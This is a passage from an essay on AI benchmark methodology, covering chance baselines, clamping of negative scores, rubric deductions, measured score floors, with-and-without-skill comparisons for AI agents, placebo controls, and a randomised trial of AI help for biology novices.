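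The leaderboard's maintainers agreed that the assumption was wrong for those questions but said they had chosen it for consistency. ekurtic first suggested correcting each question by its own number of options, then proposed grouping questions with the same number, correcting each group's average and averaging the groups. The second method needs to weight the groups by size, because ten-option questions make up 83% of the test but would count for only an eighth of the score if the eight groups, from three options to ten, counted equally. A simpler fix is to average the chance of guessing right over all the questions and use that as the baseline for the whole test.

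Correcting each question separately would also have conflicted with the clamping rule. A wrong answer to a ten-option question has a corrected value of −1/9, and these small deductions cancel out the lucky guesses. If the evaluator sets each deduction to zero, wrong answers count 0 and right answers count 1, which is the raw score, so the guesser scores 11% again.

The maintainers said they would probably include a fix in the next release, but later closed the discussion for inactivity without announcing one. The error is very unlikely to have changed the overall ranking much. Faulty answer parsing affected rankings on the same leaderboard far more. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, Hugging Face re-scored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 after its software had rejected some correct maths answers because of their formatting, and some models moved more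 than 200 places.

### Rubrics that deduct points

Scores can also fall below zero when graders deduct points for mistakes. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in law and finance written by professionals, each with a rubric, or list of grading criteria. A criterion is worth 1 to 10 points if it describes something a good answer contains, and −1 to −10 if it describes a fault, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code. An answer's score is the sum of the points for all criteria that apply, divided by the sum of all positive points in the rubric.

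PRBench's main result for a model is its average score over all tasks, or zero if that average is negative. A terrible answer therefore still lowers the model's result, unlike a below-chance subtask on the Open LLM Leaderboard. But a model with a negative average would get the same result as one that returned only blank answers, even though its advice was worse than no advice.

Akyürek and colleagues also propose a "min-normalized" score, which measures the distance from the lowest possible score. If *P* is the total of the positive points, *N* is the total of the negative points (a number below zero) and *x* is the points an answer gets, then the main score is *x*/*P* and the min-normalized score is (*x* − *N*)/(*P* − *N*). For a rubric with 30 positive points and one fault worth −10, the two scores compare as follows.

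| Answer | Points | Main score | Min-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns all the positive points, no fault | 30 | 100% | 100% |
| Earns half the positive points, has the fault | 5 | 17% | 38% |
| Empty | 0 | 0% | 25% |
| Earns nothing, has the fault | −10 | −33% | 0% |

The new score never goes below zero, so it needs no clamping, and the worst answer can still be told apart from an empty one. But an empty answer now gets 25%, and this figure varies by rubric. If a rubric category contains only faults, an empty answer scores 100%. To measure what the model contributed, a reader would have to subtract the empty answer's score from the min-normalised score.

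One argument for the min-normalised score is that it depends less on how an expert words a criterion. Instead of deducting 10 points for discussing the irrelevant section, the expert could award 10 points for leaving it out. The main score for an empty answer would then rise from 0 to 10/40, or 25%, while the min-normalised score would be 25% under both wordings. PRBench uses the min-normalised score to compare categories of criteria, some of which carry much heavier penalties than others, and keeps the main score for ranking models. That seems sensible, since a main score of zero has a plain meaning as long as the experts word their criteria consistently.

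Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, keep negative scores instead of setting them to zero. They asked four models 31 questions in Saudi dialect about idioms and customs that a literal reading gets wrong. Native speakers wrote the positive criteria before seeing any answers, and graders then deducted points, without limit, for each error a model introduced. An answer that is wrong and adds fabrications is "actively misleading, not merely unhelpful", in the paper's words, and should score below an empty one.

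All four models had at least one negative score, and the published figures are detailed enough to estimate how setting each negative question score to zero would have changed the results.

| Model | Average as published | Negative scores | Average with negatives set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 53.1% | 2 | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 | 52.6% | 3 | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 | 50.7% | 1 | 50.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.7% | 4 | about 45% |

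Clamping each answer's score at zero would have put GPT-5.6 first. It had the highest median and the best single answer, but also the worst, at −45% on a question about traditional footwear. Clamping the overall average, as PRBench does, would have changed nothing.

Neither ranking of the top two models is reliable. With only 31 questions and such scattered scores, the standard errors of their averages are about 4 and 6 points, much larger than the gap between the averages. The order also flips when questions are weighted by their maximum points, which gives GPT-5.6 54.3% and Kimi K3 52.9%, although Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues describe the ranking as stable under both methods. The negative scores are more useful as warnings about individual failures, and a company choosing a model for Saudi customers may well care more about the −45% score than about a half-point difference in averages.

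Their exact size is less reliable. Graders wrote the deductions after reading each answer, so a strict grader or a long answer can produce a lower score, and the paper does not measure how well graders agree. Without a fixed list of faults, there is also no lowest possible score, so the min-normalised formula cannot be used.

### Measuring the floor

The chance baseline of a multiple-choice test follows from the number of options, but other scoring methods have no equally simple rule. Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities*, asked models to decrypt 501 texts encrypted with each of nine ciphers. One measure was edit similarity, which is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the answer into the original text, divided by the length of the longer of the two and then subtracted from 1.

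Nonsense scores above zero on this measure, since any two texts written in the same alphabet have some letters in matching positions. When the researchers submitted "Lorem Ipsum", the meaningless filler text that designers use, it scored 0.18 or 0.19 on every cipher. The same text scored 0 on exact match and 0.0004 on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. The floor therefore depends on the measure, even when the task and the answers are the same.

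Using the measured floor changes how far apart the models look. These are the overall results without worked examples in the prompt, for models from 2024:

| Model | Edit similarity | Corrected for a floor of 0.18 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.48 | 37% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 26% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.22 | 5% | 0% |

Gemini's raw similarity score is almost half of Claude's. After the correction, it is about an eighth of Claude's, which fits the exact-match results much better. On AES, a modern cipher that none of the models could break, GPT-4o scored 0.19, the same as filler.

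Some results are lower still, such as a small Mistral model's 0.05 on Morse code, which Maskey and colleagues attribute partly to the model's trouble following instructions. An empty answer would score exactly 0, so filler text is only one possible floor. It is a reasonable choice for testing whether a model has read anything in the cipher. A fluent English sentence of the right length would be a tougher floor, because a model could write one without decrypting any of the text.

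Hugging Face assumed a floor of zero for both of its free-answer benchmarks, reasoning that random output is unlikely to be correct. This assumption is safe for MATH, where an answer has to match exactly, but less safe for IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions about the form of an answer. A blank answer satisfies the instructions that only forbid something, such as using commas, so IFEval's true floor is probably above zero. Running the grader on blank or filler answers would be an easy way to measure it.

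### References that random play can beat

Some benchmarks score a system on a scale between a poor reference and a good one. The scale works only if the good reference outperforms the poor one, which organisers do not always check. The Airlift Challenge, a competition to write planning algorithms for cargo aircraft, used a simulator in which bad weather and breakdowns force the planner to reschedule (Delanovic, Chiu and colleagues, *Airlift Challenge*, 2024). The first round, which ended in early 2023 (*Results of the airlift challenge*, 2023), compared entries with a policy that moved aircraft at random and a baseline that sent cargo by the shortest path.

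In January 2023, jkolen (2023), in *Score Normalization*, listed 22 tests on which the random policy had beaten the baseline. On one of them, the random policy had a cost of 2,690 and the baseline 2,711, with lower costs being better. Put the random policy at 0 and the baseline at 1, and the normalised score is:

(cost − 2,690.3) / (2,710.7 − 2,690.3)

An excellent plan with a cost of 2,600 scores −4.4, and a bad plan with a cost of 2,800 scores +5.4. The scale is reversed, and it exaggerates the differences because the two references are only 20 units apart. Clamping negative scores to zero would have made the scoring worse, since the excellent plan would get 0 and the bad one would keep its 5.4. Subtracting each plan's cost from the baseline's would have ranked the plans correctly, with savings of 111 and −89.

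The organisers replaced the baseline with a slightly different one. Random movement still scored higher than the baseline on a few levels, because the baseline waited for closed routes to reopen while random movement sometimes got the cargo through. The organisers dropped those levels, which fixed the scores but also removed some situations where waiting was a bad plan and a good entry might have stood out.

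Evaluators can avoid the division by asking only whether a system matches the reference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *IDA-Bench*, took 25 data-analysis projects that people had published online and counted an AI agent as successful if its predictions were at least as accurate as the human's. They measured the human's accuracy by re-running a trimmed version of the original code on the benchmark's own split of the data, so both were tested on the same data. The best agents of early 2025 succeeded on 40% of the tasks.

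A pass/fail comparison cannot score a worse result above a better one, but it gives a near miss the same score as a blank submission. It also does not show whether the human's result was hard to match. One of the agents, DeepSeek-R1, at one point submitted the median of the training data as its prediction. Scoring such a trivial entry on every task would reveal any human results that a system can match without analysing the data.

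## AI agents run with and without a tool

Evaluators can measure the baseline for an AI agent's tool directly by running the same agent on the same task without the tool. Li and colleagues built SkillsBench to make this comparison for skills. They published the individual runs, so other researchers could check how much of the reported uplift comes from the skills, from chance, or from faults in the runs without skills.

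### How SkillsBench compares the arms

Contributors proposed 400 tasks for SkillsBench and reviewers accepted 87, which range from analysing earthquake data to building pivot tables in Excel. Each task has a written instruction, at least one skill and a hidden test script. In each run, the agent gets the instruction and a fresh copy of the working environment, which in one arm also contains the skills. The instruction never mentions the skills, so the agent sees only their names and descriptions and decides which to open. A run passes only if its output meets every check in the test script. Li and colleagues tested 18 configurations (combinations of a model and a harness) three times per task in each arm, for a total of 9,396 runs.

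The average pass rate rose by 16.6 points, from 33.9% without the tool to 50.5% with it, and individual configurations gained between 4.1 and 25.7 points. The normalised gain of 25.5% is the average of the configurations' separate normalised gains. Calculating it from the two average pass rates gives 25.1% (16.6/66.1). The two results are close because no configuration had a baseline above 51.5%, so none was near 100%, where normalised gain becomes erratic.

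Agents passed less often with the skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Each task had 54 runs with the skills and 54 without. The losses were small, and the largest was 7.4 percentage points, or four fewer passes.

Li and colleagues measured the 16.6-point gain in what they call an optimistic scenario. They chose skills from the top quarter by quality, required each task to be "significantly easier with Skills", and rejected tasks where they could not measure a difference between runs with and without skills. Someone who downloads an average skill for an average task should expect a smaller gain.

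In the extra arm with self-written skills, the agent studied the task in one session and wrote skills without solving it. It then attempted the task in a fresh session with only those skills.

| Configuration | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

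Li and colleagues read the records of individual runs after finding these losses of 8.1 to 11.5 points, which clamping would have changed to zero. On one task, the agent wrote a skill with an instruction to convert units that needed no conversion, and it reported a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. On another task, the agent spent so long writing the skill that it never produced an answer.

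However, 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs examined never opened the self-written skills. These runs came from tasks with extreme gaps, so the other runs may differ. But if most agents didn't open the skills, the skills can't explain a loss of 11 points, and something else must have differed between the arms. Three things may have contributed. The benchmark's maintainers changed the test for the mass task ten days after the runs, so that it also accepted the reading the agent had used. The Claude Code runs with self-written skills used a higher effort setting than their baseline. Eight of the 261 Gemini runs are missing, though they could account for at most 3 of the 11.5 points Gemini lost.

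### Are the losses real?

Zhang and Long grouped 7,554 of the public runs into 1,421 cells, each for one configuration on one task. Their snapshot includes more configurations than the published results, though some cover only part of the tasks, and its average uplift is 18.7 points. Skills raised the score in 547 cells, left it unchanged in 705 and lowered it in 169. The score could not have fallen in the 58% of cells where the baseline was zero.

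Zhang and Long used a permutation test to find out which tasks had more uplift, or more loss, than chance would produce. If a skill has no effect, it doesn't matter which runs carry the label "with skill", and shuffling the labels should give differences about as large as the real one. For each of the 83 tasks in the snapshot, they did the following:

1. Shuffle the labels among the runs in each cell, keeping the number of runs per arm the same.
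2. Recalculate the task's average uplift.
3. Repeat this 100,000 times and count how often the shuffled uplift is at least as far from zero as the real one. That share is the p-value.
4. Adjust for having tested 83 tasks, so that only about 10% of the significant results should be false alarms.

A single cell can never pass this test. If an agent fails all three runs without a skill and passes all three with it, two of the 20 ways to assign the labels give a difference of 100 points, one in each direction, so the p-value is 0.10. The test therefore has to combine the results of many configurations on the same task.

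Skills significantly improved results on 26 tasks and significantly worsened them on none. Among the 17 tasks where the average effect was negative, the lowest p-value was 0.15. This is weak evidence that skills do no harm, because the tests could reliably detect only large losses. Zhang and Long estimate that with 18 configurations and three runs per arm, a task's true loss must exceed about 24 points for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The largest average loss in the data was 13.6 points. With ten runs per arm, the detectable loss would fall to about 13 points.

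In their other test, they checked whether losses recur. They took the 1,202 cells with at least two runs in each arm, set aside one run from each arm, and used the rest to pick the cells where the skill seemed to do harm. They then scored those cells on the runs they had set aside, and averaged the results over 2,000 random splits. The selected cells lost an average of 56.2 points on the runs used for selection and 9.9 points (95% interval 2.7 to 16.8) on the runs set aside.

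Most, but not all, of the apparent harm disappeared. Some of the skills may really hurt some agents, even though no single task shows it clearly. Zhang and Long also warn that runs in the same arm may share a fault, such as a network failure, which would make a loss recur without the skill causing it.

### Choosing the better arm is clamping

Zhang and Long's "best of two" rule takes the higher score in each cell, with or without the skill. This adds max(0, *s* − *b*) to the baseline score *b*, where *s* is the score with the skill, so the gain equals the uplift with negative results set to zero. Always using the skill adds 18.7 points to the baseline, and the rule adds another 5.24. Setting negative results to zero in each cell would therefore give an uplift of about 23.9 points, 28% more than the signed average.

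The table shows how many points this rule and three others that Zhang and Long tested gained over always using the skill. The last two rules use a random forest, a type of statistical model, to predict a skill's effect from 17 features such as the baseline and the size of the skill.

| Rule | On the runs used to decide | With shuffled labels | On held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use whichever arm scored higher | +5.24 | +9.7 | −1.61 |
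| Use the skill if the baseline is below 80% | +2.92 | +4.5 | +0.12 |
| Use it if the forest predicts a gain | +2.95 | +6.5 | −0.01 |
| Use it if the forest also predicts a low risk of loss | +2.12 | +5.7 | −0.33 |

None of the rules has a clear benefit on held-out runs, though all of them look useful on the runs they were built from. The last rule skips the skill in 85% of the cells with losses, but this isn't good evidence that it works, because it also skips 94% of the "losses" when the labels are shuffled and skills can have no effect.

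### Does shuffling overstate the noise?

The 9.7 points in the first row overstate how much noise alone adds to a clamped average, because many skills in the real data have large effects and shuffling turns those effects into apparent noise. The figure would be accurate if no skill had any effect.

Take an agent that always fails a task without the skill and always passes with it. Its results never vary, so there is no noise to measure. Shuffling the labels of its three failures and three passes still produces random differences. Of the 20 ways to assign them, 9 give the skill arm one more pass than the other and 1 gives it three more. The average clamped uplift is:

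(9 × 33.3 + 1 × 100) / 20 = 20 points

The number of losses has the same problem. Shuffling produced an average of 328 cells with a loss, almost twice the 169 in the real data. But in 365 cells, the agent failed every run without the skill and did better with it. These cells can't show a loss in the real data because a score of zero can't fall, yet shuffling creates a loss 20% to 50% of the time when each arm has three pass/fail runs. If all 365 cells had three such runs per arm, they would account for between 73 and 183 of the 328 losses.

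The permutation test is still a valid way to check whether the results are consistent with skills doing nothing, and the 26 significant tasks show that they are not. But because the shuffled figures describe a world in which skills do nothing, they are poor estimates of the noise in the real results. As Zhang and Long point out, the 169 losses are not harmless just because 169 is fewer than 328.

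In the real data, clamping added 5.24 points in total, which sets a tighter limit on how much noise can have added. Some of those points may come from real losses. An evaluator could estimate the noise more directly by comparing runs within one arm, for example by treating half of the no-skill runs as if they had used the skill. This comparison never mixes passes caused by a skill with failures caused by its absence.

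### Faults in the no-tool arm

The two arms should differ only in whether the agent has the tool. In SkillsBench, however, some "no-skill" runs in the OpenHands harness had its 48 built-in skills. The benchmark's maintainers checked 184 start-up prompts from the skill arm and found the same 48 in 155 of them. In those 155 prompts, the task's own skills made up only 2% to 13% of the skills listed.

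It is hard to tell which way this shifts the result. Useful built-in skills would raise the baseline, so the task's skills would add less, while useless ones might make the right skill harder to find in a long list. Three models ran in both OpenHands and their maker's own harness. Skills added an average of 15.3 points in OpenHands and 20.9 in the makers' harnesses. Zhang and Long don't attribute the gap to the built-in skills, because three models are too few and one of them had a higher baseline in OpenHands.

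The maintainers also flagged 58 of 2,333 runs for abnormal skill loading or for skills leaking into the no-skill arm. Trials with people have a similar problem when control-group members use a chatbot anyway, but someone evaluating agents can inspect the prompt and delete the skill files. *SWE-Skills-Bench* removes any existing skill folders before each run.

Telling the agent to ignore the tool is a weaker method than removing it. In *Agent Skills Matter* (2026), the skill stays installed in the no-skill arm, and the prompt warns the agent that opening it counts as a failure even if the task succeeds. The two arms therefore differ in their instructions as well as in the skill. The warning might make the agent overcautious about opening files and lower its score, which would make the skill look more helpful than it is.

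Reusing old runs saves money, but the company hosting the model may have changed it in the meantime, and the measured uplift would then include the effect of that change. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) compares new runs with skills to earlier runs without them on four of its six sets of tasks, and acknowledges that it cannot rule out such a change. Repeating a few of the old runs alongside the new ones would be a cheap check for a large change.

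### Grading rules that only the skill contains

SkillsBench forbids skills from containing answers to a specific task. Zhang and Long found three tasks where the skill instead contained a rule that the grader enforced but the task instruction left out.

In one task, the agent must calculate the distance between an earthquake and the edge of a tectonic plate, accurate to 0.01 km. The great-circle distance, the usual way to measure distance on a globe, is 3,553 km. The expected answer is 3,878 km, which comes from a particular flat map projection. The skill specifies this projection, but the instruction doesn't specify any. When Zhang and Long submitted answers calculated in three different ways, only the one using the skill's projection passed.

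Another task requires a spreadsheet with formulas. The grader reads only the saved results of those formulas, so a formula that no program has calculated counts as empty. The skill includes an instruction to recalculate the file before saving. Zhang and Long ran the grader on two copies of a workbook with the same 143 formulas. The copy with saved results passed all six tests, and the copy without them passed three. The last task is about floods but doesn't define a flood, and only the skill specifies which official threshold to use. Zhang and Long relied on reading the code for this task.

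Agents averaged 5.0% on these three tasks without the skills and 79.6% with them, an uplift of 74.6 points. The tasks make up 4% of the cells but 18% of the total uplift. Leaving them out lowers the average uplift from 18.7 to 16.1 points.

An agent without the skill may do the work correctly and still fail because it guessed the wrong convention. This lowers the baseline, which makes the skill look better, and can mislead people about what the agent got wrong. Li and colleagues describe a run on the earthquake task in which the agent answered 3,562 km, and they attribute the error to a wrong coordinate for the plate boundary. But the answer is within 10 km of the great-circle distance, so it seems more likely that the agent failed because it lacked the rule about the projection.

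One could object that skills are meant to teach conventions. An accountancy firm might write a skill because its reports must follow a house format that no outsider could guess. If the firm's checks enforce that format, the uplift is real and the firm should care about it. Li and colleagues therefore advise skill authors to focus on details that the test checks and the agent cannot infer.

That advice helps an agent pass the checks, but the uplift of 74.6 points is therefore weak evidence that the skill made the agent better at geology or spreadsheets. One more sentence in the instruction might have raised the baseline almost as much. Running the agents again with the rule stated in both arms would test this. Zhang and Long note that the skills also contain broader guidance. They have written the corrected instructions but have not run agents with them, so it is unknown how much of the 74.6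 points would remain.

### Testing one skill at a time

*SWE-Skills-Bench* starts from individual skills, rather than from tasks as SkillsBench does, and tests whether each skill helps with the work it is meant to cover. It has ten coding requirements for each of 98 software-engineering skills, derived from the skill's text. Four configurations attempted each requirement once with the skill and once without, which gives 3,920 pairs of runs.

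Averaging over the four configurations leaves ten signed differences per skill. The benchmark applies a sign-flip test to these. If the skill has no effect, each difference was equally likely to have had the opposite sign, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sets of signs. The p-value is the share of these sets that give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one. If all ten differences have the same sign, the p-value is 2/1,024, or about 0.002.

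Clamping would invalidate this test. Setting the losses to zero in ten random differences leaves only gains and zeros. Six gains and four zeros are enough for a p-value of 0.03, so a useless skill would often show a statistically significant benefit.

With 98 tests at the 5% level, chance could produce about five significant results. The benchmark had six, for four helpful skills and two harmful ones, so some of these are probably false alarms. The two largest effects are more convincing. A skill for Viper, a configuration library, raised the pass rate on checks by 17.7 percentage points, and agents used the library in all 40 runs with the skill but in only 20 of the 40 without it. A skill for asynchronous Python code lowered the pass rate from 83.2% to 66.2%, and the rate fell in all four configurations.

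*SWE-Skills-Bench* also has more direct evidence of harm than the loss counts from SkillsBench. One skill's template puts workflow files in a different folder from the one the task names. An agent with the skill followed the template and failed 14 of 16 checks because the files were in the wrong place. Without the skill, it passed all 16. Across the benchmark, 118 pairs had a loss of at least 50 points. In 39 of them, the required file was missing or misplaced only in the run with the skill.

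The average uplift is still only 0.3 points, compared with 16.6 in SkillsBench. One reason may be that the agents already passed 76.6% of the checks without help. Another is that SkillsBench rejected tasks on which skills made no difference. SkillsBench itself also found a below-average uplift in software engineering, at 11.6 points.

### Comparing agents that gain with agents that lose

A skill may help one agent and hurt another. In *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the 87 SkillsBench tasks with three models in each of three harnesses. On 32 tasks (36.78%), the same skills raised the pass rate for some combinations of model and harness and lowered it for others.

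Noise can easily produce such a pattern. With three runs per arm, the agent from the earlier example that passes 70% of the time in both arms shows a gain in about 33% of comparisons and a loss in another 33%. Nine such configurations have a 94% chance of producing at least one gain and at least one loss. Tasks that every agent always passes or always fails would never show both, so an overall rate of 37% would not be surprising even if skills had no effect. The records of individual runs are better evidence. In some, Cheng and colleagues saw agents struggle to carry out a procedure the skill recommended.

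Choosing cases by their measured uplift exaggerates differences in uplift between models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 607 tasks in *Evolving to Match Capabilities* and found that skills gave every model a small average gain, with no clear pattern by model strength. They then selected 103 tasks, mainly ones where the strongest models gained at least 10 points, and at least 10 more than the weakest. On those tasks, skills raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered that of Gemma-4-E4B, a much smaller model, by 8.8 points.

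The selection rule guarantees a gap of this kind, because it keeps tasks where the strong models had lucky runs with the skill or the weak ones had unlucky runs. Yang and colleagues use the 103 tasks to study why weak models fail to follow a skill, and the tasks may still be suitable for that. They later had models rewrite the skills over five rounds. For that experiment, they reran the original skills during the same period and used the new scores as the baseline, which prevents luck in the first runs from being mistaken for an effect of the rewriting.

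### Supplying the skill or letting the agent find it

SkillsBench gives the agent the right skills for each task, but an agent in ordinary use has to find them in a library full of irrelevant ones. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes three arms to separate using skills from finding them: no skills, skills chosen by an expert, and a whole library from which the agent chooses. It subtracts the same no-skill baseline from the other two arms. An error in that baseline would change both uplifts equally, but would not affect the difference between them, which estimates how much the agent loses by having to search.

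Agents increasingly keep notes between sessions, and a note about a past success can do the same job as a skill, so Dong and colleagues run every arm with memory off and again with it on. They also give each task the same set of tools in every harness, because a harness with better built-in tools would have a higher baseline and seem to benefit less from skills. If a network or licence failure ends a run, they repeat or flag the run instead of counting it as a failure by the model.

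Dong and colleagues have not yet published results, and the benchmark has only four tasks so far. They plan to calculate confidence intervals by repeatedly drawing four tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the uplift each time. Four tasks allow only 35 different draws, so the intervals will give little information about tasks outside the set, however many models and runs the study includes.

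*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* uses a different baseline for the same problem. Its group mode puts the same distracting skills in both arms and adds the target skill to only one. The uplift then shows what one more skill contributes to a library the agent already has, which is the figure a team needs when considering a single new skill. Dong and colleagues' baseline has no library, so their uplift also includes any harm from the irrelevant skills. A team needs that figure when deciding whether to install a library.

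Some studies leave out the no-skill arm because their question doesn't need it. *SkillJuror* (2026) tests whether agents do better when a skill is split into parts that they open as needed, and its baseline is a flat version of the same skill. A gain over that baseline shows that the new structure is better, but agents could still do worse with either version than with no skill.

### When zero uplift has two explanations

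People who maintain libraries of skills want to remove those that a newer model no longer needs. Several published rules remove a skill when its uplift is close to zero. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Beyond Gain* that uplift is zero both for an agent that scores 100% with and without the skill and for one that scores 0% either way. The first agent has absorbed what the skill teaches, while the second can't do the task even with help.

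Any measure that equals zero whenever the two scores are equal, such as the difference or the logarithm of the ratio, will give both agents the same result, however many runs are made. Clamping negative results to zero makes the ambiguity worse, because a skill that does harm then also gets a zero.

Wang and colleagues instead look at the score without the skill. They generate a task from each skill, run the model on the task without the skill, and count the skill as unnecessary for that model if the score is at least 80%. A high score might only mean that the task was easy, so they accept the result only if some other model gains more than 10 points from the skill on the same task. This check rejected almost half of the tasks on which the model scored 80% or more.

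They compared their rule with a published uplift rule, which removes a skill when its uplift is within 10 points of zero. Among skills for tasks the model failed in both arms, the uplift rule removed 57.5% and theirs removed none. This comparison is biased toward their rule, because they defined those skills partly by a low score without the skill on the same runs. When they used one task to apply the rules and another to classify the skills, their rule still had a large advantage, removing 14% against 45% for the uplift rule. On SkillsBench, 28 of the 31 skills that the uplift rule removed were for tasks that no run in either arm had passed in full.

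Whether removing such a skill is a mistake depends on the purpose. A user whose agent fails with or without the skill loses nothing today if it is removed. Wang and colleagues have a public library in mind, where removing the skill would record that the model can do the task, and nobody would know that the skill needed repair. Their rule also has a drawback, because it doesn't depend on the score with the skill. It would remove a skill that raises a model's score from 85% to 100%, which the uplift rule would keep.

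Wang and colleagues also avoid a problem in Zhang and Long's tests, where the same lucky baseline runs decided whether to skip a skill and supplied the score for skipping it, by testing the model on separate tasks. Decisions based on a single task are still not very reliable. Across pairs of tasks for the same skill, their rule's decisions had an agreement of 0.42, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.23 for the uplift rule.

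### Placebo skills

A skill gives the agent specific guidance but also more text to read. Li and colleagues point out that some of the uplift in SkillsBench could come from the extra text, and they call for comparisons with random or irrelevant text of the same length. Such a placebo would separate the effect of a skill's content from the effect of adding text.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) includes this comparison. Agents passed 68.3% of data-science tasks with no skill, 67.5% with an AI-written skill on data science, and 66.9% with guidance of the same length about office supplies. The uplift of the data-science skill is therefore −0.8 points against no skill and +0.6 against the placebo. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

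67.5 − 68.3 = (67.5 − 66.9) + (66.9 − 68.3) = 0.6 − 1.4 = −0.8

The sign of the result depends on the baseline, although the data don't show a clear effect in either direction. The 95% interval for the difference is −2.2 to +3.4 points between the skill and the placebo, and −3.4 to +0.6 points between the placebo and no skill.

*SkillCenter* (2026) compares three skills retrieved by keyword search from a large library with a placebo of three irrelevant skills. The retrieved skills never beat the placebo or the baseline without skills. A skill chosen to fit the task made a decisive difference only when it contained conventions that the agent could not have known. *SkillCenter* deliberately uses such conventions in one set of tasks and reports those results separately, whereas SkillsBench includes its three tasks with undisclosed rules in its main average.

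*Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tests a skill that asks a model to write code by proposing hypotheses and trying to refute them. It recommends a placebo of equal length as a default control, and also uses an arm with only the skill's headings to check whether the structure is enough without the detailed instructions. These controls help to explain why a skill works, but they don't replace the no-skill arm, because a user deciding whether to install a skill is choosing between that skill and none. If long text distracts the agent, the distraction is part of the skill's effect for that user, and only a comparison with the no-skill arm includes it.

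A placebo is also hard to use when the agent decides what to read. An agent working on an earthquake problem probably won't open a skill about office supplies, so the placebo adds only a name and a short description to the prompt, while the real skill adds several pages. To match the amount of text, the evaluator has to insert both skills directly into the prompt, but then the experiment no longer tests whether the agent can find and choose the right skill.

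## Trials with people who do and do not have AI

Unlike an AI agent that starts each run with no memory of the last, a person who has solved a problem with a chatbot's help remembers it and can't then show how they would have done alone. Researchers therefore usually compare different people, or the same people on different tasks. In a randomised controlled trial, they choose at random who gets the AI. With enough participants, the two groups are similar in skill, tiredness and stubbornness, so the difference between their average results estimates the AI's effect.

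Most trials assign each person to one group for the whole study. These trials need many participants because differences in ability add noise. Some researchers randomise tasks instead, so that everyone works in both conditions. This removes much of the noise, but participants may use what they learned from the AI in the tasks they do without it.

People with AI normally have the internet too, so the uplift is what AI adds to a search engine. The uplift depends on what the search engine offers and how much time people get to use it.

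### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work on five tasks over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to a group with AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The staff who graded the results did not know which group each participant was in. The researchers preregistered their main outcome, which was completing all three core tasks.

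Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) managed this. The uplift is −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly −9 to +6), and the uplift ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

Clamping would turn the −1.4 into 0, which many readers would take to mean that AI makes no difference. The data are too imprecise to show that, because they are consistent both with AI cutting the completion rate by three quarters and with AI more than doubling it. Two more successes in the AI group would have made the uplift positive.

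Hong and colleagues used a one-sided significance test, which can show that the AI group did better but not that it did worse. The p-value of 0.759 means that if AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four. A one-sided test may be acceptable in a study about dangerous capabilities, but a developer who wanted to know whether AI misleads beginners would need a two-sided test.

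A non-significant result also does not prove safety. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend following it with an equivalence test, which checks whether the plausible effects all fall within limits set in advance. The upper end of this trial's interval is 2.62, so it passes if the limit is a fivefold increase, the example they give, but fails if the limit is a doubling.

The sign of the uplift changes with the outcome.

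| Outcome | With AI | Without AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 points |
| The easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | +13.5 points |
| The same task, among people who stayed to the end | 79.7% | 62.5% | +17.2 points |

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21. The researchers then fitted a statistical model with shrinkage to all five tasks at once and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit.

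These results are compatible with the difference of −1.4 percentage points. The model's estimated ratio for the full three-task sequence is 1.32, which would raise a completion rate of 6.6% to 8.7%. At that rate, between six and seven of the 77 people would have succeeded, rather than four. Chance could easily account for a shortfall of two or three people. AI may also help people start tasks that nearly all of them still fail at the last step.

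However, the researchers chose the pooled model and the 22 steps after seeing how few people finished. Picking an outcome afterwards can bias the result upwards, much as clamping does. To guard against this, Hong and colleagues label those analyses as later additions and report the main outcome first. The 17.2 points in the last row may also be biased, because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance that randomisation created. That figure excludes 13 people from the AI group and 12 from the other group, so any distortion is probably small. On balance, a modest benefit seems more likely than none.

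The trial's weakness was its low baseline. When Hong and colleagues planned it, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In fact, 6.6% of the internet group finished. At that rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, to about 12%, so it could easily have missed an effect that a safety team would care about.

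In a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors points out that experts used to disagree about how much novices could do unaided, and that later trials can now be compared with the baseline this one measured. The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

### Novices on computer-based tasks

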